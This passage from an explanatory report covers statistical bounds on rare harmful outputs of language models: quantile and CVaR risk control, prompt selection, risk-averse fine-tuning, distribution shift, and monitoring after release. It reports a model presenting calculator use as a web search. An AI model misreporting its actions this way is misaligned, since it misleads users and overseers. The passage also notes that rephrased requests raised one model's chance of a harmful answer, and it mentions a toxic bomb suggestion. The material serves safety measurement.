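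The simplest case is a single quantile. Suppose a developer has 3,500 responses and wants to know what toxicity the worst 7.5% exceed. About 262 responses should lie above that quantile, but the number varies with the sample. With 95% confidence it is at least about 237, so the 237th-highest toxicity in the sample is an upper bound on the quantile at that confidence level. If the developer compares 20 prompts, any of the 20 bounds could be wrong. To keep 95% confidence in all of them together, the developer divides the 5% chance of error by 20 and uses roughly the 220th-highest toxicity for each prompt.

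Snell and colleagues bound all the quantiles at once, in three steps:

1. They calculate how far the ranks of a random sample can plausibly stray from their expected positions.
2. For each observed loss, they use this to find a lower limit on the share of all losses that are no larger.
3. They turn these limits into an upper bound on the whole quantile curve.

Averaging the top of that curve gives a bound on CVaR too. The sample contains no information about losses beyond its maximum, so the method sets them to the largest possible loss.

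In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) use these bounds to choose a chatbot's standing instructions, or prompt. They compared 20 prompts on 3,500 queries and required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of at most 0.05 (α = 0.075 in the notation used here). From the prompts that passed, they chose the one whose responses were most helpful. On new queries, the chosen prompt stayed within the limit, but the prompt that was most helpful overall exceeded it. With that prompt, the model suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster in the response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity. Given the same question, the model with the chosen prompt refused to help.

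This is an improvement, but the guarantee still permits 75,000 responses above the toxicity limit in every million. A much smaller α would need far more data. For one prompt, even the highest of 3,500 losses gives a 95% confidence bound only on the quantile at α of about 1 in 1,200. At α = 10⁻¹¹, the developer would need the same 300 billion samples as before. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the original bounds tend to overestimate risk and discusses tighter ones, but no method that uses only the ranks of the losses can avoid this sample requirement.

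### Training on the worst responses

Developers can also train a model to improve its worst responses. Usually, a separate reward model scores responses according to human preferences, and training raises the average score. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average with CVaR, so training uses only the lowest-scoring fraction α of each batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work.

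CVaR training suits failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. With batches of 100 responses, a one-in-a-million failure appears in only one batch in 10,000, so the model has little chance to learn from it. The reward model must also recognise the failure as bad. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure instead. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures found, but an estimate based on the model's activations might work even when nobody has found one.

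Some training methods use quantiles for reasons other than caution about rare events. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses one as a baseline to make training models to reason more stable. The model answers a question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with a quantile of the group's rewards. On hard questions the model then learns only from its correct answers, and on easy ones only from its mistakes.

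### When future queries differ from the sample

All the forecasts and guarantees above assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, and Angell and colleagues checked their forecasts on a random split of one set of queries.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence from real use. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

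Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. When Williams and colleagues compared the old and new conversations within the same simulation, the largest error was about 2.5, so changes in what users asked had a modest effect between these releases. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better for most behaviours that changed substantially. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations.

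If a developer has examples of the new queries but no scores for the responses, Zollo and colleagues can correct the bound. They give more weight to old queries that resemble the new ones and add a margin for errors in the weights. For a set of deliberately harmful queries, the uncorrected bound on median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual value. It also applied to the median, which is much easier to bound than a rare extreme.

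A small change in the queries matters far more when the target probability is tiny. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) measures such a change by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If the total variation is 0.001, a failure probability of 0.075 can rise to at most 0.076, but a probability of 10⁻¹¹ can rise to about 0.001, a hundred million times as high.

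A small change in use can cause such an increase. If one query in a million comes from a new application in which the model fails one time in a thousand, the overall failure probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a hundred times the target for a billion queries. Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rephrasing. If someone deliberately searches for such wordings, as attackers of image classifiers search for inputs that cause errors, the frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk.

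Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live queries after release, so that a rise in the highest elicitation probabilities can warn the developer before a failure occurs. This would work best for gradual changes. If a new application accounted for one query in a million, a monitor sampling 10,000 queries a day would take about 100 days on average to sample the first one. By then, a model answering two billion queries a day would have failed about 200 times.
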